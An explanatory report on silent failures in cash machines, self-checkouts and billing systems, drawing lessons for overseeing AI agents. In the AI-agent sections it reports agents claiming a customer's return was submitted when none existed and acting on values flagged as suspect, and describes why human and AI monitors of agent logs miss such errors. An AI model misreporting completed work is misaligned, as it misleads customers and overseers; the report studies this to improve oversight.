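# Silent failures in cash machines, self-checkouts, benefits and billing systems, and what they predict for the oversight of AI agents

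## What a silent failure is and how one comes to light

A silent failure is a fault in which a system gives a wrong result while appearing to work, so it keeps running and no alarm reaches anyone who acts on it. Automated systems such as cash machines, shop tills, mortgage software and the programs that decide benefit claims have failed this way for years before the institutions running them noticed or admitted it. Companies now hand similar work to AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as browsers, files and payment systems. The people who oversee those agents have to look for the same kind of error.

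An invented water company bills a million households a month. If its billing software crashed at two in the morning, nobody could miss it, because no bills would go out and staff would be on the phone to the supplier by nine. If an update instead made the software charge the £6 standing charge twice to any household that changed tariff during the month, the program would still run to the end and the bills would still leave on time. With one household in 10,000 affected, 100 bills a month would be wrong. Most of those households would pay by direct debit and never open the envelope. The company's books would balance, because the sum it billed would equal the sum it received. The households would be the loss bearers (the people who pay for an error until someone corrects it), and they could go on paying for a decade.

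### Three steps to detection

Before anyone can correct the double charge, the error has to leave a trace, meaning a record or effect that differs from what a correct system would have produced. Someone has to notice the trace, and then someone with the authority to change the outcome has to act on it.

A customer can easily see the error if the bill lists the standing charge on two separate lines, but if it prints only a total, they would need last month's bill and the tariff sheet to find it. Suppose one customer does find it and phones. The clerk apologises, refunds £6 and closes the case. The failure is over for that household, but the clerk can't change the software, and the other 99 keep overpaying unless somebody counts the refunds.

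Detection can fail at any of these points. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in a single personal-assistant system built on AI models. For months, 67 of the system's automatic checks ran no code but were recorded as passes, so they could not reveal the faults they should have exposed. A log entry recorded that one component had dropped into a cruder mode, but nobody read it for five days. In another case, an error message reached the operator two days in a row, but each program that passed it along had removed part of the information about the cause, and the operator could not act on what was left.

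### Detection channels

A detection channel is a way an error can come to light. The main channels differ a good deal in which errors they can expose.

| Channel | What can come to light | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks and alarms | Faults a designer foresaw, such as a blank field or a negative total | Wrong results in a normal form; faults in the alarm itself |
| Customer complaints | Errors that hurt someone who can work out the right answer and finds it worth the trouble | Small losses, errors in the customer's favour, errors that only the operator's records could prove |
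| Staff reports | Odd patterns across many cases | Faults in parts of the system that staff never handle |
| Audits | Errors in the items an auditor picks | Errors outside the sample, or ones the auditor does not recognise |
| Reconciliation, the comparison of two independent records of the same events | Mismatches between the records | Errors present in both records, as in the water company's bills and receipts |
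| Court cases | Internal documents that a judge orders the operator to hand over | Losses too small to sue over |
| The press | A pattern among people who each thought they were alone | Errors whose victims do not know they are victims |

It is harder to say how often each channel works. There is a large count for a related problem, employee fraud, which the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases. Tips exposed 43% of them, and 55% of the tips came from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from vendors. Internal audit came next, at roughly a third of the rate for tips, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. The typical fraud had run for 12 months when it was detected. Fraud is only partly comparable to software failure, because fraudsters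 try to hide their traces and software faults do not. On the other hand, 84% of the fraudsters showed some behavioural warning sign that a colleague might have noticed, and faulty software gives no such sign.

Wu gives figures for system errors rather than fraud, though from one system with one operator. The operator caught about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output as an ordinary user would. During most of the incidents, 4,286 automatic tests of the code and 827 further checks showed nothing wrong. The tests caught almost none of the silent failures partly because any error they did catch never became one, and Wu concedes that the operator may have been unusually attentive. Still, the result fits the fraud figures in that people who come across the output while going about their own business find a lot that formal controls miss.

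### The arithmetic of sampling

An institution that does not want to wait for complaints can check a sample. Suppose a share *p* of all transactions is wrong. One transaction, picked at random, is right with probability 1 − *p*. If the picks are independent, all *n* of them are right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For the water company, *p* is 1 in 10,000. An auditor who checks 100 bills has a chance of 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%, of finding a wrong one. Checking 100 bills every month, the auditor would take more than eight years on average to find one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to check about 30,000 bills. (In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* checks.) Even that sample would contain only three wrong bills on average, which a busy auditor could easily attribute to typing mistakes.

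Finding no errors in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that errors are rare. Even if 3% of the bills were wrong, 300 times the true rate, an auditor who checked 100 bills would find no errors about one time in twenty.

The formula also assumes, optimistically, that cases are chosen at random and that the checker recognises every error. An auditor who samples only households with a settled tariff will never find the double charge, however many bills they check. If a checker recognises only a fraction *d* of the errors they see, *p* in the formula becomes *dp*. With *d* at 0.4, the 30,000 checks have a 70% chance of catching the error instead of 95%.

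That value of *d* is not especially pessimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills supervised an AI agent that wrote short programs, some with planted defects. Participants readily identified defects that made the automatic checks fail. When the checks passed despite a defect, they fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 instances they did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum, but in 23 of those the checking was generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task. In 35 instances they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not see what it meant. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

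Success rates varied widely around the average. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing error in which the agent's code ignored refunds, while one of 12 fixed the error in the hardest task. So *d* depends heavily on the error, and an auditor cannot know its value for an error nobody has thought of yet.

### Why people watch reliable machines badly

The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about operators in process industries, with some examples from flight decks. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better, then leave a person to watch for the rare occasions when it does not. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.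 Managers can make the operator keep a log, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

Bainbridge's other argument probably matters more for billing and benefits. A computer following fully specified rules works too fast, and on too many variables, for a person to check in real time whether it has applied them correctly. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and a water bill that is £6 too high looks acceptable. Automatic control can also compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until it is too late to correct, so Bainbridge recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

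The half-hour limit does not apply directly to a clerk who reviews cases one at a time at their own pace. Experiments on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, are closer to the clerk's situation. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 such experiments with 19,774 participants in all. It distinguishes errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

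In one of the 35, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to score 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the design. Each mammogram came with a suggested score. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

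Even if the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder, a different experiment, with a control group, makes difficulty an unlikely explanation for the effect in general. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants judged whether patterns had more dark or light cells. On the patterns where the simulated AI gave wrong advice, people who saw the advice without a warning about errors were wrong about 35% of the time, while people working alone were wrong 4% of the time.

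Some studies find far less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimating how much of a tissue sample was tumour abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The rate is lower partly because the 560 include assessments where the advice was right. The experts also made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, and Romeo and Conti cite evidence that people who see the machine's answer first are more likely to follow it when it is wrong. Motivation also seems to matter. Of 13 studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while evidence of bias was much weaker or absent among experts doing their own kind of work.

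So automation bias is real, but its strength varies widely. It should be worst where the checker sees the computer's figure first, has no independent estimate to compare it with, and loses nothing by agreeing. Many clerks who handle complaints about a computer's figures are in that position.

### The same steps for AI agents

An AI agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions, picks an action such as a web search or a refund, gets the result and picks again, perhaps dozens of times, before it reports that the job is done. Its overseer may be a person who reads that report, a person who reads the log of steps, or another AI model that reads the log. To catch a failure, any of them still needs a trace of it, has to see that trace, and has to be able to act on it. The trace may be missing. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026)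 deals with tools that return a well-formed reply, marked as successful, with a wrong number in it. In other cases, the agent says it has submitted a customer's return when no return exists. AI models that judge such logs often miss this, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), because they treat confident wording as evidence that the task is complete.

A full log may also fail to reveal an error. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm work with a web-browsing agent that displayed its steps and screenshots. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In a later test, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not make their final verdicts meaningfully more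 accurate. Even when an error is detected, an agent may not act on the warning. In the tests in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, agents gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time after being warned that a value was suspect, compared with 1.7% when the surrounding software withheld the value. More reliable agents will cause less harm, but they may be harder to watch. Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies to agents Bainbridge's point that overseers find it harder to stay attentive when errors are rare.

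### Which failures leave a record

The cases that follow, from cash machines to benefit systems, were chosen because they are well documented. Courts, auditors, official inquiries or researchers left enough records to reconstruct who knew what and when. This favours failures that somebody eventually exposed, so the cases can't show what share of failures never comes to light. Wu acknowledges the same limit on a smaller scale. The 22 incidents lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, but the list omits any failure still silent when the study closed, so the longest may have lasted more than 60 days. The selection also favours big losses that fell on people with a reason to fight. An error like the water company's, which took £6 at a time from households that never open the bill, would probably not be included.

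## Cash machines: disputed withdrawals in Britain and the United States

A phantom withdrawal is a cash-machine debit that the account holder did not make or authorise. In the 1980s and early 1990s, banks in Britain and the United States ran similar machines and received similar complaints of phantom withdrawals. American law required a bank to refund the money unless it could show that the customer had authorised the withdrawal. British banks generally replied that their systems could not be wrong, and some customers who kept complaining were put on trial. The trials and lawsuits revealed details that the banks would otherwise have kept private.

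### How a phantom withdrawal arises

The main study of the causes is *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) by Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed victims' statements, searched the literature, and drew on his experience designing cryptographic equipment for the financial sector. He was also the expert adviser to hundreds of customers suing British banks. He left many of the banks unnamed and withheld some material for legal reasons. The study is therefore good evidence of how cash machines went wrong, but it can't show how much of the total loss each cause accounted for.

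Some of the thieves were bank staff. In a case from Hastings, a clerk issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each, or £8,600 in all. A quirk in how the bank produced statements let him keep the thefts off the ones the customer received. When she complained, the bank did not believe her and harassed her. It identified the clerk only because he felt guilty and confessed.

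Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 staff that issued cards and PINs through its branches might expect about two thefts of cards and PINs every business day. He based this very rough estimate on the observation that banks dismissed about 1% of their staff each year for disciplinary reasons. For this bank, that means 500 people a year, or about two per business day, so the estimate amounts to one theft for every dismissal.

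Other phantom withdrawals involved no thief. Branch accounting systems, built up over decades, sometimes duplicated a debit or posted it to the wrong account. A machine could also debit an account without paying out. In Quimbee's summary of *Porter v. Citibank, N.A.*, a New York case, a customer said this had happened to him three times, for $500 in total. Bank employees testified that the machine balanced after the first attempt and held a surplus of only $90 after the other two. But they also said that it was out of balance once or twice in a typical week, and that a customer sometimes received the previous customer's money. If so, a balanced machine was weak evidence that the customer had been paid, because the cash paid out still matches the debits when the next person takes it.

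Banks also handled cards and PINs badly. Criminals who intercepted the post caused roughly 30% of British payment card losses. At one bank, managers kept staff theft low by requiring two people to control unissued cards and PINs, until a well-connected colleague abolished the rule to cut costs. Losses rose tenfold, and the managers in the affected departments kept quiet to protect their careers. At one small institution, a programming error gave every customer the same PIN. Staff took a long time to notice because strict security rules kept them from handling any PIN letter but their own.

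Anderson found that most cash-machine fraud came from implementation errors and bad management. Designers of cash-machine security had mostly prepared for attackers with the skills of an intelligence agency, who would break the codes that protected the PINs. Only two of the more technical attacks he collected had caused losses, and he thought both could equally count as implementation failures.

### How often it happened

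In June 1992 the Economic Secretary to the Treasury, the minister responsible for bank regulation, claimed that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made in Britain each day. As the customers' lawsuit went on, the official figure rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, and then 1 in 34,000, about 44 times the minister's rate. Anderson's best guess at the true rate was about 1 in 10,000, on the grounds that branch staff still chased complainants away and many people fail to notice a single wrong debit.

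He then applied that rate to a single customer. Somebody who uses a cash machine once a week for 50 years makes 52 × 50 = 2,600 transactions. At 1 in 10,000, they should expect 2,600 / 10,000 = 0.26 problems, which he rounded to a one in four chance of having a problem at some point. The exact chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999^2600, or about 23%. The same calculation gives very different results for the other rates.

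| Error rate | Errors per day in 3 million transactions | Chance of at least one in 2,600 transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 3 million (the minister) | 2 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 250,000 | 12 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 34,000 | 88 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 (Anderson) | 300 | 23% |

The last column assumes that bad debits are spread randomly across customers, but a thief with a working card tends to use it repeatedly, as the Hastings clerk did. If that happens, the same number of bad debits would fall on fewer customers, and the lifetime risk would be below 23%.

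In *Liability and Computer Security*, a paper from the following year, Anderson calculated that even at the banks' own rate of 1 in 34,000, a billion transactions a year would produce about 30,000 phantom withdrawals and other malfunctions. If victims noticed 10,000 of those and the banks denied liability, a few hundred might reach the police.

### Signals that the banks misread or never received

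English banks argued that a computer security problem would scatter disputed withdrawals at random around the country. Most happened near the customer's home or workplace, so the banks concluded that customers had been careless with their cards and PINs. But a dishonest employee at the local branch would also tend to use machines in the customer's neighbourhood. If, say, nine in ten disputed withdrawals would be local under either explanation, then learning that a withdrawal was local doesn't change the odds between them. A duplicated debit would also look local, because it copies a withdrawal that the customer made at a machine they use.

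A central list of complaints might have helped to distinguish between the explanations, for instance by showing that many victims shared a branch. The banks had no such list, which Anderson described as an intelligence failure, so the customers' lawyers had to start one. Arthur (2005), in *How ATM fraud nearly brought down British banking*, reports that the barrister Alistair Kelman put the litigants' details into a database to look for patterns.

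Companies were in a better position than individuals. Their finance staff reconciled the bank's records with their own, asked for the voucher behind any unexplained debit, and got a refund if the bank couldn't produce one. A cash-machine customer had no independent record to compare with the bank's.

The security modules that protected the banks' cryptographic keys issued a warning when a key failed a basic check, which could mean that someone was experimenting with the system. Usually the bank's main computer had no software to pass the warning on to anyone who could act on it.

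### Judd v. Citibank and Regulation E

The American approach is often traced to a small case in New York, *Judd v. Citibank* (1980). Dorothy Judd sued for $800 that had left her account on two afternoons when, according to her testimony and a letter from her employer, she was at work. Citibank produced printouts of the withdrawals. A branch manager, who was not a computer expert, testified that only the customer knew the secret code and that no employee could retrieve it from the computer. The judge, John Marmarellis, ruled for Judd. He described the question as "who (or what) to believe, the person or the machine?" and refused to rule that a credible witness contradicted by a machine faces "an unmeetable burden of proof". He also noted that the bank's own witness had described malfunctions in the system.

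Anderson writes that federal rules on refunds followed from this precedent, but the dates don't fit. Congress had already passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978. (Marmarellis may have missed it too, since he wrote that the court looked forward to legislation on the subject.)

Regulation E, which implements the Act, limits how much a customer can lose to unauthorized transfers. *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets out the current limits.

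| When the customer reports the problem | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card or code was lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | No fixed limit on transfers after day 60 that an earlier report would have prevented |

The official commentary from the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives an example. A thief takes a card on Monday, and the owner knows at once but doesn't report it until Friday. The thief withdraws $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The owner is responsible for $50 of the first withdrawal and could be responsible for all of the second. That would come to $650, but the total is capped at $500.

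The bank must also meet deadlines, which Benton (2025) sets out in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, an article for a Federal Reserve publication. The bank has 10 business days to investigate, or 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits the disputed money to the account, less at most $50, and lets the customer spend it during the investigation. For some cases, such as foreign transfers and debit card purchases in shops, the limit is 90 days. The bank can't wait for a police report before it starts investigating. If it can't establish that the customer authorised the transfer, it must treat it as unauthorised and correct the error.

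These rules put the burden of proof on the party that holds the records. They do much less to help detect errors, because the procedures start only when a customer reports an error, not when the bank finds one itself. The timetable doesn't help a customer who, like the woman in Hastings, never sees the debit on a statement.

### Denial and prosecution in Britain

British banks maintained that a cash machine could not debit an account without the customer's card and PIN. By their account, anyone who complained was lying, mistaken, or the victim of a friend or relative. In 1985 a teenage girl in Ashton-under-Lyne pleaded guilty to stealing £40 from her father because her lawyers told her she had no defence. In fact, the bank had made a clerical error and nothing had been stolen.

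The best-documented prosecution is that of John Munden, a police constable with 19 years' service. In September 1992 he came home from holiday to find six withdrawals, totalling £460, that he did not recognise. He complained to the Halifax Building Society, a mutual savings and mortgage lender, which reported him for attempted fraud. Anderson appeared for the defence and published his notes of the trial as *Card Fraud and Computer Evidence* (1994).

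The Halifax's technical support manager had written its online system in 1971 and was still responsible for it. He told the court that software failures could not create false transactions, because any error in a program written in the language he had used would make it crash. He believed, in other words, that the system could not fail silently. He had checked the mainframe's records for error codes, found none, and looked no further. Yet the Halifax's programmers changed the system two or three times a week. The Halifax also had another 150 to 200 unresolved transactions from the previous three or four years, and he had investigated none of them because nobody had asked him to. The branch's policy was to keep the records that compared each machine's cash with its transactions for two years, but it could not produce them for the two machines in question, although the withdrawals were only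 17 months old.

The magistrates convicted Munden in February 1994. Before his appeal, the prosecution produced a report in which the Halifax's accountants stated that its systems were secure. The defence then won an order giving Anderson access to those systems, but tried unsuccessfully for nine months to enforce it. According to Anderson's *John Munden is acquitted at last!*, the judge held that when a case turns on a computer, the defence must be able to test whether anything makes it fallible. He excluded the computer evidence, the prosecution could not proceed, and Munden was acquitted almost four years after he complained. The judge's principle is hard to reconcile with the presumption that computers work correctly, which English courts later relied on in the Post Office cases.

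Other prosecutions failed for similar reasons. Police charged Norma Hendy, in Plymouth, and Philip De Mott, a taxi driver in Great Yarmouth, after phantom withdrawals from colleagues' accounts. In both cases, the defence demanded the bank's internal security documents, the bank would not supply them, and the case collapsed. Anderson acknowledges that this defence works whether or not the defendant is guilty, so the acquittals show only that the banks would not or could not support their claims in court, not what caused the withdrawals. Nobody seems to have established who or what took Munden's £460.

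By the time of Munden's trial, the banks had formally stopped claiming that their systems were infallible. According to Arthur, they agreed in April 1993 to limit customers' liability for disputed withdrawals to £50, and at a hearing the following month their solicitors admitted one by one that the systems could fail. This account comes from papers that Kelman filed while claiming his fees for the customers' lawsuit, so it may exaggerate his part in the change. Under a new code of banking practice, the banks accepted the burden of proof, but Anderson found that they considered it met once they had stated that their computers were working and that they knew of no fraud at the time and place of the withdrawal.

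Similar disputes continued after British banks introduced cards with chips. Jane Badger, who worked for the police, was charged with fraud after disputing withdrawals from her account with the bank Egg. In 2008 a judge found that she had no case to answer. Egg's evidence was a printout with a code that might or might not have meant that the machine had read the card's chip. The prosecution gave up after Anderson advised the defence to ask for the underlying logs, as he recounts in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Justice, in one case at least* (2008). Alain Job sued the Halifax over £2,100 and lost. The judge relied on printouts from log files to find that the machines had read the chip on his real card, according to Finextra's *Court sides with Halifax in chip card clone case*. By then the card no longer existed, and neither did a cryptographic code that could have settled whether the machine had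 authenticated the chip.

On paper, British and EU law is now much closer to the American position. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, as the law firm Ashurst notes. Britain implemented the directive in its Payment Services Regulations 2017. When a customer denies authorising a payment, the provider must prove that it authenticated the payment and that no technical fault affected it. A record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer agreed. Customers must still protect their PINs and passwords, so a bank can argue that a customer was grossly negligent.

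### Did making banks pay improve security?

A bank that has to pay for errors has a reason to prevent them. In 1993 Anderson wrote that the American refund rule had helped promote security technologies such as cryptography and video. He argued that the British policy instead encouraged dishonest employees, who knew the bank would probably ignore complaints.

A year later, his own research showed a more complicated situation. British banks and building societies had bought special hardware to protect PINs, while most American banks, which were liable for the losses, just encrypted them in software. He concluded that British banks wanted the hardware mainly so they could cite it when fighting customers' claims. American banks would gain only the added security, which they generally did not think was worth the price. In high-risk areas such as New York and Los Angeles, they installed cameras,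 which can show who made a withdrawal.

So liability probably changed what banks bought, although it did not make American banks spend more on protecting PINs. Its effect on fraud is much less clear, because Anderson gives no comparable fraud rates for the two countries, which also differed in crime, machines and networks. The evidence that American banks treated honest customers better is much stronger than the evidence that their machines were more secure.

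British bankers objected that refunds on demand would bring an avalanche of false claims. Anderson answered with an estimate from a 1991 trade journal article that customers' misrepresentations cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year. That is a small sum for a large bank, but the United States then had more than 10,000 commercial banks, most of them small, so if the figure is a simple average, the industry was losing over $150 million a year. It is also hard to see how anyone could have counted the false claims that succeeded. Still, American banks went on operating cash machines under this rule for decades, which would be surprising if the British bankers had been right.

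### When an AI agent makes the purchase

An AI agent that buys the wrong thing creates a different kind of dispute. Everyone may agree that the agent made the payment with credentials the customer gave it, but disagree about whether the customer authorised that purchase. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders 500 apples instead of five. The association represents American banks, and its report followed a meeting in autumn 2025 that included regulators, card networks and consumer groups.

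Regulation E has an exception that could decide such cases, covering customers who give somebody else an access device. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* defines an access device as a "card, code, or other means of access" to the account. If the other person goes beyond what the customer allowed, the customer may have to bear the loss, at least until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

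Lawyers disagree about what this means for AI agents. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law presumes that a transfer is authorised once the customer has given an agent payment credentials, even if the agent exceeds its instructions. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) instead warns banks that AI purchases could dramatically increase their liability. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear at best whether the exception applies to AI agents.

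A 1981 cash-machine case, reproduced by Counsel Stack, shows how much can depend on the word "furnish". A stranger beside the machines asked to borrow a Citibank customer's card, supposedly to test whether the neighbouring machine worked, and two withdrawals of $200 followed. The court found for the customer, who had handed over his card but not his code. The owner of a shopping agent would find that argument harder to use, because the owner has deliberately given the agent everything it needs to pay.

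Credit cards may offer more protection than debit cards. A credit card payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that has exceeded its instructions. But the cardholder can also dispute goods that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The card networks voluntarily go further than the law and charge cardholders nothing for unauthorised transactions. This protection still depends on what counts as unauthorised, and the Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may send payments through cheaper systems, outside the card networks, that don't offer it. In April 2026 Visa launched a service that helps to verify agents. Verification can expose an impostor but can't show that a genuine agent understood its instructions, and the payment processor Worldpay still describes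 the liability rules as unsettled in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*.

British regulators have not settled the question either. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, committed to considering whether payments made by AI agents need new rules, as Payment Expert (2026) reported. The UK government's *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026, asked whether to update the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments. Authentication is awkward because an agent may pay while its owner is asleep, but British and EU rules generally require two independent proofs of identity when a customer starts an electronic payment. Each proof is something the customer knows, has or is, as the law firm Freshfields (2026) explains.

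Responsibility is clearer when an AI agent works for a business than when it works for a shopper. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority told firms in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. According to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, neither the United States, the EU nor Britain had a specific law on shoppers' own agents as of November 2026.

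A bank judging a dispute may know little about what happened. Its records can show that the agent used valid credentials, much as Citibank's printouts showed that somebody had entered Judd's code. The customer's instructions are more likely to be in the logs of the company that runs the agent. The Consumer Bankers Association expects banks to struggle to explain what an agent did or why, or to identify patterns of failure across customers. If the bank has the burden of proof, it may need the other company's logs to meet it. If the access-device exception applies, the customer could lose even with a log showing that the agent ignored their instructions.

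All of this depends on the customer complaining. Mondaq's *When AI Clicks Pay* gives the example of an agent that buys a more expensive product because it misunderstood the customer's preferences. A customer who never saw the cheaper product has no reason to call the bank.

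## Self-checkout: how much loss the checks miss

When a cash machine debits the wrong account, the customer who loses money may complain, but a customer who gets an item through a self-checkout unpaid has gained and has little reason to mention it. The shop bears that loss. Most shops did not measure these losses early, even though they chose the machines and hold all the records. When one large grocer checked whole baskets at random, the share with errors was 15 times as high as routine checks at five retailers had shown.

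Self-checkout comes in two main forms. At a fixed machine, customers bring their shopping to a till and scan it there. With scan-as-you-shop, they scan each item with a handheld scanner or their own phone as they pick it up, then pay at the end.

### How goods leave unpaid

The most common loss is a missed scan, where an item goes into the bag without registering. Some customers do this on purpose and others don't notice. Packaging can also cause it. One drink had both a shipping barcode and a product barcode, and a customer who scanned the shipping barcode could believe they had paid for the drink when the till had recorded nothing.

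Customers also choose the wrong product, for instance by weighing grapes and selecting carrots from the menu. In a walkaway, the customer scans everything correctly and then leaves without paying, sometimes after a card payment fails.

Other errors cost the shop nothing at the time. A customer buying ten tins of cat food in different flavours may scan the chicken one ten times. The total is right, but the stock records are wrong for every flavour, and the shop may reorder the wrong ones. If a customer accidentally scans one tin twice, the customer bears the loss.

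Shops discover the missing goods by reconciliation. They work out how much stock they should have from deliveries and recorded sales, count what is there, and call the difference shrinkage. If the records show 140 jars of coffee and staff count 131, the nine missing jars could have passed through a self-checkout unscanned, but a shoplifter could also have taken them, or the supplier could have delivered too few. Many shops count only once a year, so by the time anyone notices the loss, the video has probably been deleted and staff have probably forgotten the day.

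### Partial and full audits

Adrian Beck, an emeritus professor at the University of Leicester, tried to separate self-checkout losses from other losses in *Self-checkout in Retail* (Beck, 2018). Thirteen retailers took part, including Walmart, Tesco and Kroger. An industry group of retailers and manufacturers, now called ECR Retail Loss, commissioned the study, and Beck was its academic adviser. NCR, the largest supplier of self-scanning systems, also gave a grant. NCR had an interest in low figures, so its funding is little reason to doubt the high ones.

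Beck had the most data on scan-as-you-shop, because retailers already audited its users. In a partial audit, the system selects a customer just before payment, and an employee checks a few of their items. Five retailers supplied the results of 17 million partial audits, covering 12% of 140 million shopping trips. One grocer also ran full audits, in which staff rescanned every item for one in every 5,000 customers, chosen at random.

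| | Partial audits | Full audits |
|---|---|---|
| Retailers | 5 | 1 |
| Baskets checked | 17 million | Nearly 20,000 |
| Baskets in which staff found an error | 2.88% | 43.4% |
| Net loss as a share of scan-as-you-shop sales | 0.31% | 4.68% |

The net loss allows for items that customers scanned twice, which partly offset the ones they missed.

The full audits all come from a single company, which weakens the comparison. Its customers may have made more mistakes than other retailers' customers, or its products may have been harder to scan. Beck advised caution for this reason, but thought the higher loss figure was probably much nearer the truth.

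The 4.68% also seems to rest on a doubtful assumption, that a faulty basket costs the same in both sets of data. The grocer's data covered error rates and basket sizes, and Beck does not mention any data on what the errors were worth. Beck seems instead to have scaled up the loss from the partial audits. The proportion of faulty baskets was 43.4 / 2.88 = 15.1 times as high in the full audits, and 15.1 times 0.31% is 4.7%. But a partial audit is much more likely to catch a trolley with ten unpaid items than one with a single unpaid yoghurt, which would make the baskets it catches worse than average and the 4.68% too high. Staff who find one unpaid item may also miss the rest, which would make the figure too low.

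At one retailer, shrinkage was 0.93% of sales in shops with scan-as-you-shop and 0.79% in shops without it. By Beck's conversion, this difference implies about half as much loss for a given amount of use as the full audits do. The sample was small, but the result is another reason to think that the true loss was below 4.68% and well above 0.31%.

### What a check of a few items should find

The gap between 2.88% and 43.4% looks like a scandal, but much of it is arithmetic. Beck calculated that a customer with 50 items has a 60% chance of making at least one error. If errors strike items independently, each with probability *q*, then

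1 − (1 − *q*)^50 = 0.6, so *q* = 1 − 0.4^(1/50) ≈ 0.018.

About 1.8% of items are therefore wrong. (Beck's chart puts the chance at 63%, which would make the rate 2.0%.) The sampling formula used earlier for water bills then gives the chance that a partial audit finds at least one error. But an employee can easily miss a double scan, because someone who picks up a tin and sees it on the customer's list has no reason to suspect that it is listed twice. Beck estimated from three retailers' data that 23% of errors were double scans. Excluding them lowers the rate of visible errors to about 1.4% of items.

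| Items checked | Chance of finding an error, if staff can see all kinds | Chance if they cannot see double scans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 13.1% |

If staff typically checked two items, 2.88% is what the full audits would predict. Beck does not report the average number of items checked. His only example is a check of five items in a trolley of 100. If five was typical, the partial audits found less than half of what the full audits would predict.

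The assumption that errors are independent is certainly wrong. The full audits found an error in 25.6% of baskets with fewer than 15 items, but if errors were independent, at 1.8% per item, even a basket of 14 would contain one only 23% of the time. Some errors seem to depend on the trip more than on the number of items. A likely example is the reusable carrier bag, which one British grocer's audits found unscanned more often than any other product. Customers may think the bag is free or should be.

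The gap remains even without that assumption. Suppose that 60% of 50-item baskets contain an error, and that each of those contains exactly one wrong item, which is the hardest case for an auditor. A random check of five items has a 5 / 50 = 10% chance of including the wrong item. The audit would then find an error in 60% × 10% = 6% of baskets, or 4.6% without double scans. Both figures are well above 2.88%.

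So if staff did check about five items, there must be another explanation. They may have picked whatever lay on top. A customer who means to steal the steak will put it at the bottom, and an employee who expects an argument may not dig for it. Beck's interviewees described audits as tense, and some retailers had begun to give staff a list of scanned items sorted by price, so that an expensive item missing from the list would stand out.

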